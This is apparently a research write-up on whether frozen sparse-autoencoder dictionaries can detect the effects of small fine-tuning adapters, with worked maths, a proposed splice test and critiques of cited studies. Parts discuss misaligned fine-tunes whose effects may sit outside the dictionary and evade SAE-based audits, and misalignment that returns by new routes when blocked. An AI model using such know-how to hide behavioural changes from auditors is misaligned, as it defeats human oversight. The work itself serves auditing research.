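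| Length 5, cosine 0.6 with an inactive latent | One | 2% | About 36% |
| Length 5, cosine 0.6 with an active latent | None | 0% | About 36% |
| Length 3, cosine 0.6 with an inactive latent | None | 0% | About 1% |
| Length 5, cosine −0.6 with an inactive latent | None | 0% | About 1% |

Four of the five shifts have zero turnover, but their captured shares range from about 1% to 36%. Turnover therefore does not distinguish the shifts the SAE misses from those it partly captures.

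A single rank-one adapter can produce several of these cases, because the scalar that multiplies its write direction varies in size and sign from token to token. The SAE might capture the adapter's effect only on tokens where this scalar is large and positive.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The 1.4% figure holds even though the dictionary vectors cannot all be orthogonal, since there are more of them than dimensions. With the active set fixed, the reconstruction can only move within the space spanned by the 50 active vectors. On average, a random shift has 50/3,584 of its squared length in that space, whatever the angles between the vectors, and no encoder can capture more than that.

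Overlapping vectors affect which latents respond. Mayne and colleagues describe two latents whose vectors had a cosine of −0.82, so a decrease along one looked like an increase along the other. In the last row of the table, a latent of this kind could switch on and capture much of the shift, though its label might mislead an auditor about what had changed. Encoder vectors longer than 1 also increase every change in pre-activation in proportion to their length, so even a random shift can switch more latents on or off.

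The assumption that few latents are near their thresholds is probably the weakest. Suppose there are 30 latents per unit of pre-activation around the threshold. The random shift moves each pre-activation up or down by about 0.067 on average, so about two latents switch, one on and one off. Turnover is then 4%, even though neither latent is related to the shift.

Switches like these can make the reconstruction worse. If a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 2 and a pre-activation of 1.9, a shift that adds 0.2 makes its value jump from 0 to 2.1. The reconstruction then moves more than ten times as far along that vector as the activation did. In the example, each such jump lowers the captured share by about 14 percentage points, so a few of them would make it negative.

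In a TopK SAE, the latent that switched on in the second row would have to replace another. If that other latent had a value of 2, turnover would be 4% instead of 2%, and the captured share would fall from 36% to about 20%.

There is evidence that active sets can be quite unstable. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, put between one and five adjectives before a noun, as in "yellow shovel", and compared the latents active on the noun itself. Between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents typically switched off, and the share rose with the number of adjectives.

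Bolik and colleagues also looked at the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers. On the noun, about 80% had pre-activations near zero, and few were strongly negative. Most had therefore fallen below the threshold without a strong push in the opposite direction. Adding an adjective may change an activation much more than a small adapter does, and these figures do not show how far above the threshold the latents started. Still, they make it unsafe to assume that an unrelated shift will leave the active set unchanged.

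### Why behaviour can still move

Suppose that a model is about to choose between two answers, A and B. Let $g$ be the gradient of the log-odds of A over B with respect to the activation $x$, which means that $g$ points in the direction that raises the log-odds fastest. For a small shift,

$$\Delta \log\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} \approx g^\top \delta.$$

If the gradient has length 0.5 and its cosine with a shift of length 5 is 0.8, the log-odds change by 0.5 × 5 × 0.8 = 2, which multiplies the odds by $e^2 \approx 7.4$. If there are only two possible answers, this raises a probability of 10% to about 45%.

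This calculation does not use the dictionary. Suppose the shift is $3d + 4u$, where $d$ is the latent's vector from the second row of the table and $u$ is a unit vector at right angles to it. If the gradient points along $u$, its cosine with the shift is 0.8 and the log-odds change by 2, as above. The SAE then captures 36% of the shift's squared length but none of its effect on the answer. If the gradient pointed along $d$ instead, the part the SAE captures would produce the whole effect.

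The approximation is exact when the activation feeds directly into the output probabilities. For a simplified model of this kind, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) shows that steering multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The log-odds between any two tokens therefore change in proportion to the steering strength.

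Real models can follow the same rule quite closely. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards five personas, such as a psychopathic one, while giving it up to 128 examples of the persona's answers. In their account, steering shifts the log-odds in proportion to its strength, and this shift adds to the effect of the examples. Their mathematical model predicted the probabilities at steering strengths it had not been fitted to, with an average correlation of 0.98.

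The effect of a given change in log-odds on behaviour depends on where the log-odds start. A rise of 2 takes a probability from 0.25% to 1.8% if they start at −6, but from 27% to 73% if they start at −1. Bigelow and colleagues point out that a slight change in steering can therefore cause a sudden change in behaviour when the model is near the tipping point. A small adapter could likewise change behaviour a lot on some prompts and hardly at all on others.

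The first-order formula is less reliable for large shifts. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) use the same kind of approximation in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* to estimate how much each latent contributes to a behaviour. They warn that the approximation works only if the gradient stays roughly constant over the range of the change, and that it is poor on the flat part of a sigmoid, where the gradient is near zero but a larger change would matter.

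A more basic objection is that a shift unrelated to the dictionary might also be unrelated to the gradient. A random direction in 3,584 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.017 with the gradient, and a shift along it would change the log-odds by only about 0.04. But fine-tuning favours directions that change the output, and the mathematics does not settle whether those tend to be in the dictionary. The directions that later layers respond to most are plausibly ones that earlier layers often write to, and an SAE trained on the original model should have learned many of them. However, SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction of typical activations, and a direction can strongly affect the output while contributing little to the variance of those activations.

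### Small effects add up

The effect on behaviour does not have to come from one large shift. To first order, the effects of shifts on different tokens at the same layer add up:

$$\Delta \log\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} \approx \sum_t g_t^\top \delta_t.$$

Suppose a prompt has 40 tokens, each with a shift of length 0.125 and the same gradient length and cosine as before. Each shift changes the log-odds by 0.05, so all 40 together change the log-odds by 2. But at each token, the shift would raise the pre-activation of a latent by only 0.125 even if the latent's vector lay exactly along the shift, so hardly any latents would switch on or off.

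The next-token probabilities depend only on the last token's activation at the last layer, so attention must combine the effects spread across tokens into that activation. In the example, if the gradient there also has length 0.5, its shift must have a length of at least 4. An SAE at a late layer may therefore register a change that one at a middle layer misses.

Contributions from different layers also add up, provided one counts only what each adapter newly writes and not the accumulated shift at every layer. If 40 layers each contribute 0.05, an SAE halfway through the model receives a shift that accounts for only half of the final effect. Small changes also accumulate over an answer, because its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. An average rise of 0.1 in log-probability per token makes a given 20-token answer 7.4 times as likely.

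### The splice test

Whether the coded or the uncoded part carries the behaviour can be settled by experiment. The splice test runs the original model and adds one part of the shift at a time, on every token at the layer where the SAE was trained:

$$x + \hat{\delta} = \hat{x}' + e, \qquad x + (\delta - \hat{\delta}) = \hat{x} + e'.$$

The first run combines the fine-tuned model's reconstruction with the original model's error, and the second combines the original model's reconstruction with the fine-tuned model's error. If the behaviour appears in the first run, the latents contain what an auditor needs. If it appears only in the second, the part of the shift that produces it is not in the latents.

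Adding only the change in the reconstruction is better than replacing the whole activation with $\hat{x}'$. Replacing it would also remove the original error, which would damage the model for unrelated reasons. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) takes the same precaution when it edits single latents in a vision model.

A third run should add the whole of $\delta$. If all the adapters are at or before the chosen layer, this reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly. If some come later, the third run shows how much of the behaviour comes from the shift in the stream at that layer, which is the most that the two parts of $\delta$ could explain.

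The closest existing experiment compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders, which are dictionaries learned jointly from both models, on a middle layer. They made the same two splices and ran the results through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured how much each splice narrowed the gap between the predictions obtained from the base model's activations and the real chat model's predictions.

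Over whole responses, splicing in the chat model's reconstruction closed 59% of the gap, and splicing in the reconstruction error closed slightly more. Over the first few tokens, the reconstruction closed 78% and the error closed far less. Chat training changes a model much more than a rank-one adapter does, but these dictionaries were trained on both models and still left much of the difference in the error. A frozen dictionary has never been trained on the fine-tuned model, so there is little reason to expect it to capture more of the difference.

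The two figures add up to more than 100%, so the effects of the two parts need not be additive. This can be partly due to the choice of measure. If the log-odds of a harmful answer start at −3 and each part of the shift adds 1, either part alone raises the probability from 5% to 12%, but both together raise it to 27%. It is therefore better to compare log-odds on fixed text before comparing rates of misbehaviour in freely written answers.

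The test also needs a control for size. In the first row of the table, the uncoded part accounts for almost 99% of the shift's squared length, and a vector that long might affect the output whatever its direction. A random vector of the same length would show how much of the effect is due to length alone. Engels and colleagues made a related comparison within a single model by adding back different parts of the reconstruction error. Each part restored the model's performance roughly in proportion to its size.

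A splice test could resolve a question left open by *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026). Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose 20 latents at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both induce and suppress misalignment, and penalised fine-tuning for moving them in the harmful direction. Training on bad financial advice normally made 40% of the model's test answers misaligned. The strongest penalty reduced this to 2.8%, but also made more answers incoherent. The misalignment gradually returned when training continued for more epochs.

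Ustaomeroglu and Qu traced the new route to layer 20 or earlier, because misalignment still returned when they froze all the later layers but disappeared when they replaced the layer 20 activation with the original model's on each token of the answer. They searched again and found other latents at layer 20 that could steer the behaviour. Blocking these as well kept misalignment lower, so at least part of the new route used latents in the dictionary. They suggest that some of it may also use directions the chosen latents do not cover. Replacing the whole activation replaces both the part the autoencoder captures and the part it misses. Replacing each part separately would show how much of the returned misalignment it accounts for.

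## How much do the active latents change in fine-tuned models?

In the most direct measurement, reinforcement learning on mathematics problems replaced about 28% of the active latents at a late layer. Nobody appears to have published a figure for a rank-one adapter, so the claim that such an adapter leaves the active set almost unchanged is a conjecture.

### Turnover after reinforcement learning

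Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 13 training checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they encoded the activation at the last token of each prompt with the same TopK SAE, which keeps 32 latents active. At layer 27, near the model's output, the overlap with the original model's active latents fell from 1.0 to 0.716, so training had replaced about five of the 32 latents.

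A turnover of 0.28 lies between the values Mei and Ma found for swapping a first name in a prompt (0.22) and making small changes to its punctuation (0.31). It is also slightly less than the effect of adding adjectives to a noun, since five latents out of 32 is about 16% and Bolik and colleagues found 20% to 60%. These comparisons are rough because the models and SAEs differ.

Only about ten latents changed much in average value. The largest change was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, so turnover may well be lower in early layers.

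The changed latents also account for much of the new behaviour. When Du and colleagues added the decoder vectors of the strengthened latents to the original model's activations, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. Most of this gain came from better formatting, and random directions did not produce the same peak. An auditor could therefore have learned a good deal about this fine-tune from the latents.

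However, Du and colleagues trained this SAE on activations from the original model and all the later checkpoints together, so it could learn directions that only the later checkpoints use. An SAE trained on the original model alone might have missed these directions and shown a different turnover.

### Full fine-tuning with frozen dictionaries

Chopra did use frozen dictionaries, with the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers and a 1,152-dimensional residual stream. Chopra fine-tuned all the model's parameters separately on four tasks: logical inference (MultiNLI), mathematical word problems (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. Chopra then encoded activations from layers 7, 13 and 22 on held-out examples, using publicly available JumpReLU SAEs for the original model with about 16,000, 65,000 and 262,000 latents.

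The table gives the cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models at the end of training, first for the raw activations and then for the latent values of the widest SAE. The last column is calculated from the raw cosine.

| Task | Training examples | Raw, layer 7 | Latent, layer 7 | Raw, layer 22 | Latent, layer 22 | Shift length at layer 22, relative to the activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
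| MultiNLI | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 | 28% |
| GSM8K | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 | 25% |
| WildJailbreak | 2,000 | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 | 20% |
| Tool calling | 50 | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 | 22% |

Chopra concludes that fine-tuning leaves the activations largely undisturbed and that the SAE reveals a hidden change. But a cosine of 0.960 is not as close to "no change" as it looks. If the two activations have the same length, then

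$$\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert} = \sqrt{2(1-\cos\theta)} = \sqrt{0.08} \approx 0.28.$$

The activation of a token with this cosine has therefore shifted by 28% of its length. The shift is still at least 28% if the activation's length also changes, because it can't be shorter than $\sin\theta$ times the original length.

The latent cosine is lower partly because the two measures treat the average activation differently. Activations in a layer often share a large constant component, which raises the raw cosine, but an SAE can represent this component with its constant terms instead of its latents. If the constant component makes up 90% of each activation's squared length and doesn't change, a raw cosine of 0.960 corresponds to a cosine of 0.60 for the rest, close to the 0.557 Chopra found for the latents. Chopra does not report the cosine after subtracting the average, so it is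 unclear how much of the gap this explains.

A latent cosine of 0.557 also says little about turnover. If both models had the same number of active latents, all with equal values, it would mean a turnover of 61%. But the same cosine can occur with no turnover at all, if the values change enough. It can also occur with a turnover of 99%, if one very strong latent stays active and the other 49 are new. (The paper's introduction gives 0.509 for this case instead of 0.557, without naming the SAE's width.)

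Fine-tuning clearly changes the latent values, more so in later layers, and a small amount of training is enough. The latent cosine at layer 22 was 0.740 after 400 MultiNLI examples and 0.873 after 50 tool-calling examples. There was no second fine-tune on neutral text, so it is unclear how much of the change is specific to the task and how much any training would cause.

### What the flip test counts

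Chopra's second test comes closer to measuring turnover, because it counts latents that switch on or off (flips). It takes the activation shifts on up to 2,000 tokens, subtracts their average, and finds the main directions in which they vary. It then moves 500 of the original model's activations along each direction in turn, by one standard deviation of the shift.

The test then looks for directions that cause unusually many flips. For each of these, Chopra took the ten latents that flipped most often and used a language model to sort them into categories such as code, reasoning and safety. The reported totals of 10 to 50 "flipped features" are therefore ten times the number of unusual directions, not counts of all the latents that flipped.

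This undermines one of the paper's main conclusions, that safety training mostly affects early layers. WildJailbreak has 30 flipped features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, but these come from only three unusual directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. In the table above, its latent cosine is 0.898 at layer 7 and 0.707 at layer 22, which suggests a larger effect at the later layer. Some of the percentages also rest on very few latents. For example, code features make up 40% of the flips for MultiNLI at layer 22, but that is four latents out of ten.

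Subtracting the average shift is a particular problem for small adapters because, as Wang and colleagues found, a LoRA can act much like a fixed steering vector. If an adapter added exactly the same vector to every token, subtracting the average would leave nothing. A simpler way to measure turnover is to encode the two models' activations directly and compare which latents are active.

### Good reconstruction does not mean low turnover

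Chopra's results may seem to conflict with an older finding that SAEs usually transfer from a base model to its chat version. In 2024 tests on Mistral 7B and a small Qwen 1.5 model, SAEs trained on the base model worked almost as well on the chat model as SAEs trained on the chat model itself. The tests measured how much the language-modelling loss rose when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the activation at a middle layer. The main exceptions were a few tokens with extremely large activations and the first version of Gemma 2B, whose chat weights are unusually far from its base weights.

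These results are compatible because they measure different things. An SAE can reconstruct the chat model's activations well without using the same latents that were active in the base model. On Mistral, the base SAE used more latents for the chat model than the chat SAE did. A change in the number of active latents sets a minimum for turnover. If the number rises from 50 to 60 on a token, turnover is at least 17%, even if all 50 original latents stay active. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of only 0.1 to 0.5 on tokens that shifted strongly.

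SAEs transfer less well as a model moves further from the original. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B for five generations, each only on text written by the previous one. They compared each generation with a control model given the same amount of training on real text. By the fifth generation, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma.

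The frozen SAEs got progressively worse at reconstructing the self-trained models' activations, relative to the control. In Gemma, the gap was small at layer 5, moderate at layer 12 and large at layer 19. Training the original SAE further on each new generation removed most of the gap.

In Pythia, however, the extra SAE training did not make individual latents as useful as before. Gupte and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise concepts from the best one, two or five latents, and these still did worse than on the control model. Classifiers with access to all the latents did about as well as on the control model. In Gemma, the extra training mostly fixed this problem, so the effect is not general.

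Gupte and colleagues explain how this can happen with a simplified autoencoder that has no sparsity. Let the columns of $W$ be its decoder vectors, at right angles to each other, and let $Q$ be a rotation. The reconstruction depends only on

$$WW^\top = (WQ)(WQ)^\top,$$

so $W$ and $WQ$ reconstruct equally well. But information that was in a single latent under $W$ can be spread over many latents under $WQ$. Good reconstruction after retraining does not guarantee that a latent still means what its old label says.

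Five generations of self-training change a model far more than a small adapter is likely to. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* may be a closer parallel. It tests whether a model's activations can be used to detect that a document was in the fine-tuning data. In Pythia models, detectors did worse with the SAE's reconstruction than with the original activations, but detectors trained on the reconstruction error recovered much of the lost signal. The SAE therefore lost some of the effect of fine-tuning, although the effect measured was memorisation of text, not a change in behaviour.

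### Retraining moves the dictionary by itself

Some studies train a new SAE at every checkpoint and track how its decoder vectors move. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) builds each SAE on the previous one, since activations change only gradually during training. However, the vectors can move between checkpoints either because the model changed or because the SAE was trained further.

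*Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, an anonymous artifact for a paper under double-blind review, separates the two causes. Its null step continues training the original SAE in the same way, but on activations from the original model, so any movement in the decoder vectors must come from retraining. The experiments follow a small model with an 896-dimensional stream through supervised fine-tuning and several kinds of reinforcement learning.

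For JumpReLU SAEs at layer 18, the artifact reports a "share" of 95.1%, or 91.3% after adjusting for frozen latents. It does not define the share, but it says both figures can be recomputed from a table of decoder cosines and the fractions of dead latents, which never activate. The share is therefore most likely the decoder vectors' average movement in a null step divided by their average movement in a real one. Dead latents barely move, which lowers the average, and the adjustment corrects for this.

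If this reading is right, retraining alone produces almost as much movement as retraining and fine-tuning together. Fine-tuning may still have had an appreciable effect on the dictionary, because one minus the cosine grows with the square of the distance a vector moves. If fine-tuning moved the vectors at right angles to the movement from retraining, shares of 95.1% and 91.3% would mean that its movement was 23% and 31% as long as the movement from retraining. The artifact also repeats only the SAE training, not the fine-tuning, so another fine-tune could give a different share.

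The figure casts doubt on studies that compare separately trained SAEs without such a control, including Horn and Elliott's. It doesn't measure turnover, and it doesn't apply to a frozen dictionary, which isn't retrained. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that when SAEs had limited training compute, reconstruction could seem to have converged while the decoder vectors from different seeds were hardly more alike than random ones.

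### No measurement yet for rank-one adapters

Several studies come close to measuring turnover for a small adapter. Vetter and colleagues used rank-32 adapters and found that only 7% to 27% of latents changed at all in average value. This percentage could look low even if turnover is not, because most latents in a large dictionary may never be active on the test text and so have no average to change. It also includes latents that were active both before and after fine-tuning and changed only in strength.

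*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) applies a frozen SAE throughout fine-tuning on misalignment data. But it encodes a single activation averaged over 115 neutral prompts, which hides any changes in which latents are active on individual tokens. The SAE also has only 256 latents, so its decoder vectors can span at most 7% of the stream's 3,584 dimensions.

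Prasanth K compares adapters of rank 4 to 32 but encodes the activation shift by itself, which gives misleading latents for the reasons Mayne and colleagues describe. Drake and Eberstadt compare ranks from 1 to 64 and measure behaviour and activation shifts, but don't use an SAE.

Each part of the experiment therefore exists, but nobody seems to have combined them. Results from larger updates can't answer the question, because a rank-one adapter doesn't necessarily cause a smaller shift. Prasanth K found almost the same shift length at rank 4 and rank 32, and Rao and colleagues used a much larger scaling constant for their rank-one adapter than for their rank-32 adapters.

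### Length, direction and rank

Turnover probably depends more on the length of the shift than on the rank of the update. On a single token, $\delta$ is one vector whatever the rank of the weight change that caused it, and the conditions for a latent to switch do not depend on that rank.

In the previous section's worked example, with 50 active latents and 30 latents per unit of pre-activation around the threshold, a random shift of length 5 gave a turnover of 4%. If the latents are just as dense further from the threshold, a random shift of length 50 switches about ten on and ten off. Forty of the original latents then remain, out of the 60 that are active before or after the shift, so turnover rises to 33%.

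A rank-one adapter that writes to the residual stream shifts every token's activation at that point along the same line, so it tends to affect the same latents. A higher-rank adapter can produce shifts of the same length that point in different directions and affect different latents. Both adapters could have the same average turnover per token, even if the higher-rank one switches many more distinct latents across all tokens.

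Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, offer some evidence that changes in latents follow the overall size of the change in activations. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B and applied frozen SAEs with about 16,000 latents at four layers. The distance between the two models' latent values rose almost perfectly in step with the average angle between the main subspaces of their activations. This distance again measures changes in latent values, not turnover in which latents are active.

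They also found that a higher learning rate caused more drift at the same training loss. In a single training step, the angle grew roughly in proportion to the learning rate, while the improvement in loss grew more slowly. Two models can therefore fit the fine-tuning data equally well but differ in how much their latents have changed, so comparisons between ranks should control for learning rate.

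Mathematically, a shift's effect on the latents depends on its direction relative to the encoder vectors as well as its length. Chopra's results at layer 22 fit this. Tool calling caused a slightly longer shift than WildJailbreak (22% of the activation's length against 20%) but changed the latents much less (a cosine of 0.873 against 0.707). This is weak evidence, because the two tasks used different test texts and tool calling had only 13 test examples.

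The rank of an update could affect turnover in the active latents by changing the direction in which the update moves the model. In the series of adapters that Drake and Eberstadt trained, lower-rank updates moved the model further towards an existing persona direction. If the SAE has a latent for such a direction, the shift could switch that latent on if it was inactive, or raise its value if it was already active. Low rank alone therefore doesn't predict low turnover.

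A fairly simple experiment could separate these effects. Multiplying a trained LoRA's correction by a constant changes the length of the shift but not the adapter's rank. Researchers could therefore rescale rank-1 and rank-32 adapters until their average shifts have the same length, then measure turnover on the same text with the same frozen SAE. Random vectors of that length would show how much turnover comes from length alone, and an adapter trained on harmless data would show how much comes from ordinary fine-tuning. If turnover is the same in all four cases, length explains it. If the harmful rank-1 adapter changes behaviour but switches fewer latents than the random vectors do, the encoder responds unusually weakly to the adapter's write direction.

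## Do existing dictionaries contain the directions that adapters write?

Nobody has yet shown whether existing dictionaries contain the directions that adapters write. In the closest test, SAEs trained on the activation shifts that LoRA adapters cause had decoder vectors that hardly resembled those of SAEs trained on the original model. But random vectors would have shown about as little resemblance, and training may never have moved many of the new SAEs' vectors from their random initial values.

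### Training an SAE on the shift

Prasanth K trained four adapters for Gemma-2-9B, of ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32, on 10,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions and answers. Prasanth K then ran the original and adapted models on 2,000 of these examples and measured the shift δ on every token at six layers between 5 and 38. Prasanth K trained a new SAE to reconstruct δ for each combination of rank and layer, 24 in all. The existing dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on the original model. Both kinds of SAE had 16,384 latents for a stream of 3,584 dimensions.

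Given δ as input, Gemma Scope produced an error 1.13 to 2.46 times as long as δ. For the SAEs trained on δ, the ratio was 0.34 to 0.65 on new text, so they captured very roughly 57% to 88% of δ's squared length. Prasanth K also matched each decoder vector in the new SAEs to the most similar Gemma Scope vector, and the average cosine similarity of these pairs was about 0.071. A comparison of whole subspaces gave an average angle of about 74°.

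Prasanth K concludes that adapters work in a part of the stream that is geometrically separate from the original model's features, and that auditing tools built on the original model may fail to detect it. Each of the measurements has another explanation, so this is not strong support for the dictionary claim.

### Why Gemma Scope did worse than nothing

Gemma Scope did worse on every adapter than an SAE that always outputs zero, which would have an error ratio of exactly 1. This is probably because Gemma Scope was trained to encode whole activations, and δ is not a whole activation. Mayne and colleagues had already found that an SAE of this kind can produce strong latents even when its input is a vector of zeros.

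The reported numbers fit this explanation. Suppose Gemma Scope output the same vector $c$ for every shift, at right angles to δ. Its squared error would then be $\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + \lVert c\rVert^2$, and the average shift lengths in the paper let us calculate the length of $c$. At layer 5, that length is 40.7, 40.8, 41.6 and 42.3 for the four ranks. At layer 22, it is between 49 and 51 for all four. Gemma Scope's output therefore seems to have depended very little on the adapter. This also explains why the error ratio was highest at layer 5, where the shifts were shortest. At layers 32 and 38, the implied length rises with rank, so a fixed output can't be the whole explanation there.

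The captured share avoids this problem because the SAE encodes the two whole activations, $x$ and $x + δ$, separately. Suppose a latent's encoder constant is −4 and the activation $x$ contributes 9, so the latent has a value of 5. If the shift δ contributes 3, the value rises to 8, and the SAE registers the full change. But if the encoder receives only δ, the pre-activation is 3 − 4 = −1 and the latent stays at zero. Prasanth K stored both the original activations and the shifts, so computing the captured share properly would not require running the language model again.

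The same problem affects a count of active latents. At least 93% of the Gemma Scope latents that were active on δ were inactive on the original activation. At layer 5, only 0.32% to 0.37% were active on both, but chance alone would give about 0.37% if 60 of the 16,384 latents are active on an ordinary token. The overlap of 4% to 6% at layer 38 is probably above chance.

The low error of the new SAEs also needs a baseline. An SAE's decoder has a constant term, which can store the average shift. If the average shift made up 80% of the squared length, the constant alone would bring the error ratio down to 0.45. Without the average shift's actual share, it is unclear how much of the shift the new latents represent.

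### How similar are random vectors?

Prasanth K compares the average best match of 0.071 with an expected value of about zero for random vectors. That expected value applies to a single pair, but each new decoder vector was compared with 16,384 others, and the highest of that many random cosines is well above zero.

As Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, prove, the angles between random directions in a high-dimensional space are approximately normally distributed around 90°. In $d$ dimensions, the cosines have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.0167 for $d = 3{,}584$. If the cosines are independent, the best of $m$ is below $t$ with probability

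$$P(\text{best} < t) \approx \Phi(t\sqrt{d})^m,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $m = 16{,}384$, this probability is one half when $t\sqrt{d} = 3.93$, so the median best match is 3.93 × 0.0167 ≈ 0.066. The mean is also about 0.066.

The paper's medians range from 0.0655 to 0.0671, so a typical latent in the new SAEs was no closer to its best match in Gemma Scope than a random vector would have been.

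A few latents in each SAE, between 38 and 97 (0.2% to 0.6%), had a much closer best match, above 0.3. That is 18 standard deviations, which would essentially never happen by chance. Prasanth K doesn't report how many of the 16,384 latents ever became active. If nearly all did, the close matches would be a negligible share, but if only a few hundred did, a good part of what the SAE learned would have a related vector in Gemma Scope.

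Researchers have only recently begun to correct for chance in this way. Liu derives a similar baseline in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* for SAEs that differ only in their random seed, and it agrees with simulated dictionaries to within 0.03%. The correction matters because chance levels depend heavily on dimension. In a small transformer with 128 dimensions, the average best match between seeds eventually reached 0.73, only 2.44 times the chance level. In Pythia-410M, with 1,024 dimensions, SAEs reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the chance level. Prasanth K's average of 0.071 is 1.07 times the chance level.

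### How far apart are random subspaces?

Principal angles compare two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions at right angles to the first pair, and so on. Prasanth K took the 256 leading directions of each dictionary and treated angles above 70° as nearly orthogonal.

Two random subspaces also meet at large angles. Aubrun (2021), in *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections*, derives how these angles are distributed when the dimensions are large. For two random $k$-dimensional subspaces, let $\alpha = k/d$ be less than one half. The cosines $c$ of the principal angles then lie between 0 and $c_{\max}$, with density

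$$p(c) = \frac{\sqrt{c_{\max}^2 - c^2}}{\pi\alpha(1-c^2)}, \qquad c_{\max} = 2\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

Here $\alpha = 256/3584 = 1/14$, so $c_{\max}$ is 0.515 and the smallest angle is about 59°. The mean angle over the density is 76.6°.

| Measure | New SAEs against Gemma Scope | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Median best cosine | 0.066 to 0.067 | 0.066 |
| Mean best cosine | 0.070 to 0.071 | 0.066 |
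| Best cosine above 0.3 | 0.2% to 0.6% of latents | Practically none |
| Mean principal angle | 73.7° | 76.6° |
| Principal angles above 70° | 66% | About 75% |

The two dictionaries are therefore slightly closer together than random ones. They could be closer without sharing features, because activations vary much more in some directions of the stream than in others, and two dictionaries that both favour those directions will overlap. A stricter baseline would draw random vectors with the same covariance as real activations, as *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) does for some of its random dictionaries.

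Prasanth K reports that the mean angle stays within 2° as $k$ varies from 64 to 512, and takes this as a sign that the result is robust. But the chance level falls from 83.5° to 70.6° over that range. If the mean stays near 74°, the leading 64 directions of the two dictionaries are about 10° closer than chance, while the leading 512 are slightly further apart than chance. So the main directions of the new dictionaries may overlap appreciably with those of Gemma Scope.

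A third measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the original activations directly with the shifts, and was as low as 0.05 at layer 18. CKA is high when tokens with similar activations also have similar shifts. Rotating all the shifts together would not change it, so it does not depend on which directions they take. An adapter could write exactly along a Gemma Scope vector and still have a CKA near zero if the amount it wrote on each token were unrelated to most of what the activation contained.

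### Did the new latents learn anything?

A typical new latent might match Gemma Scope only at chance level because it learned a direction that Gemma Scope lacks, or because it learned nothing. Decoder vectors normally start out random, and the reconstruction loss doesn't train a latent that never activates. Shifts that vary mainly along a few directions may need only a small part of a 16,384-latent dictionary, which would leave the rest dead.

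The new SAEs reconstruct fairly well, but this shows only that some part of them learned something. With about 30 active latents, a completely random dictionary of this size could rebuild only about a tenth of any given shift's squared length, so the rest of the reconstruction must come from trained latents or the decoder's constant. If only a few hundred latents were trained, reconstruction could still be good while the median match was at chance level.

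The decoder vectors of active latents can also stay close to their random initial directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained a JumpReLU SAE on Gemma 2 2B and found that it explained 80% of the variance after 5% of training, compared with 86% at the end. At the 5% point, most decoder vectors were still close to their initial directions.

They then trained SAEs whose decoder vectors had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. These SAEs explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for unrestricted SAEs. In an automatic test of how well short descriptions predict when latents fire, they scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for unrestricted SAEs. A latent's direction may therefore be mostly random even if the SAE reconstructs well and the latent has a convincing label.

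However, slow movement alone does not explain the chance-level matches. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with another direction, including that of a Gemma Scope vector. Dead latents are a simpler explanation, because they would stay entirely random.

Counting the latents that never activate on a large sample of text would test this directly. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses only the SAE's weights, and counts a latent as alive if its encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.1. This works well for SAEs whose training shrinks unused weights towards zero. It could fail for other SAEs, because many start with identical encoder and decoder vectors, and a latent that training never changed would pass with a cosine of 1.

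Undertraining could also produce chance-level matches. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that when training is short, even SAEs that differ only in their seed can match hardly better than random ones. This may apply to Prasanth K's SAEs, which trained on about a million vectors in ten passes.

### How much do two ordinary SAEs share?

Prasanth K notes that the study lacks a comparison between two SAEs trained separately on the original model. If those SAEs also matched poorly, a poor match with the new SAEs would not be evidence of an effect from the adapters.

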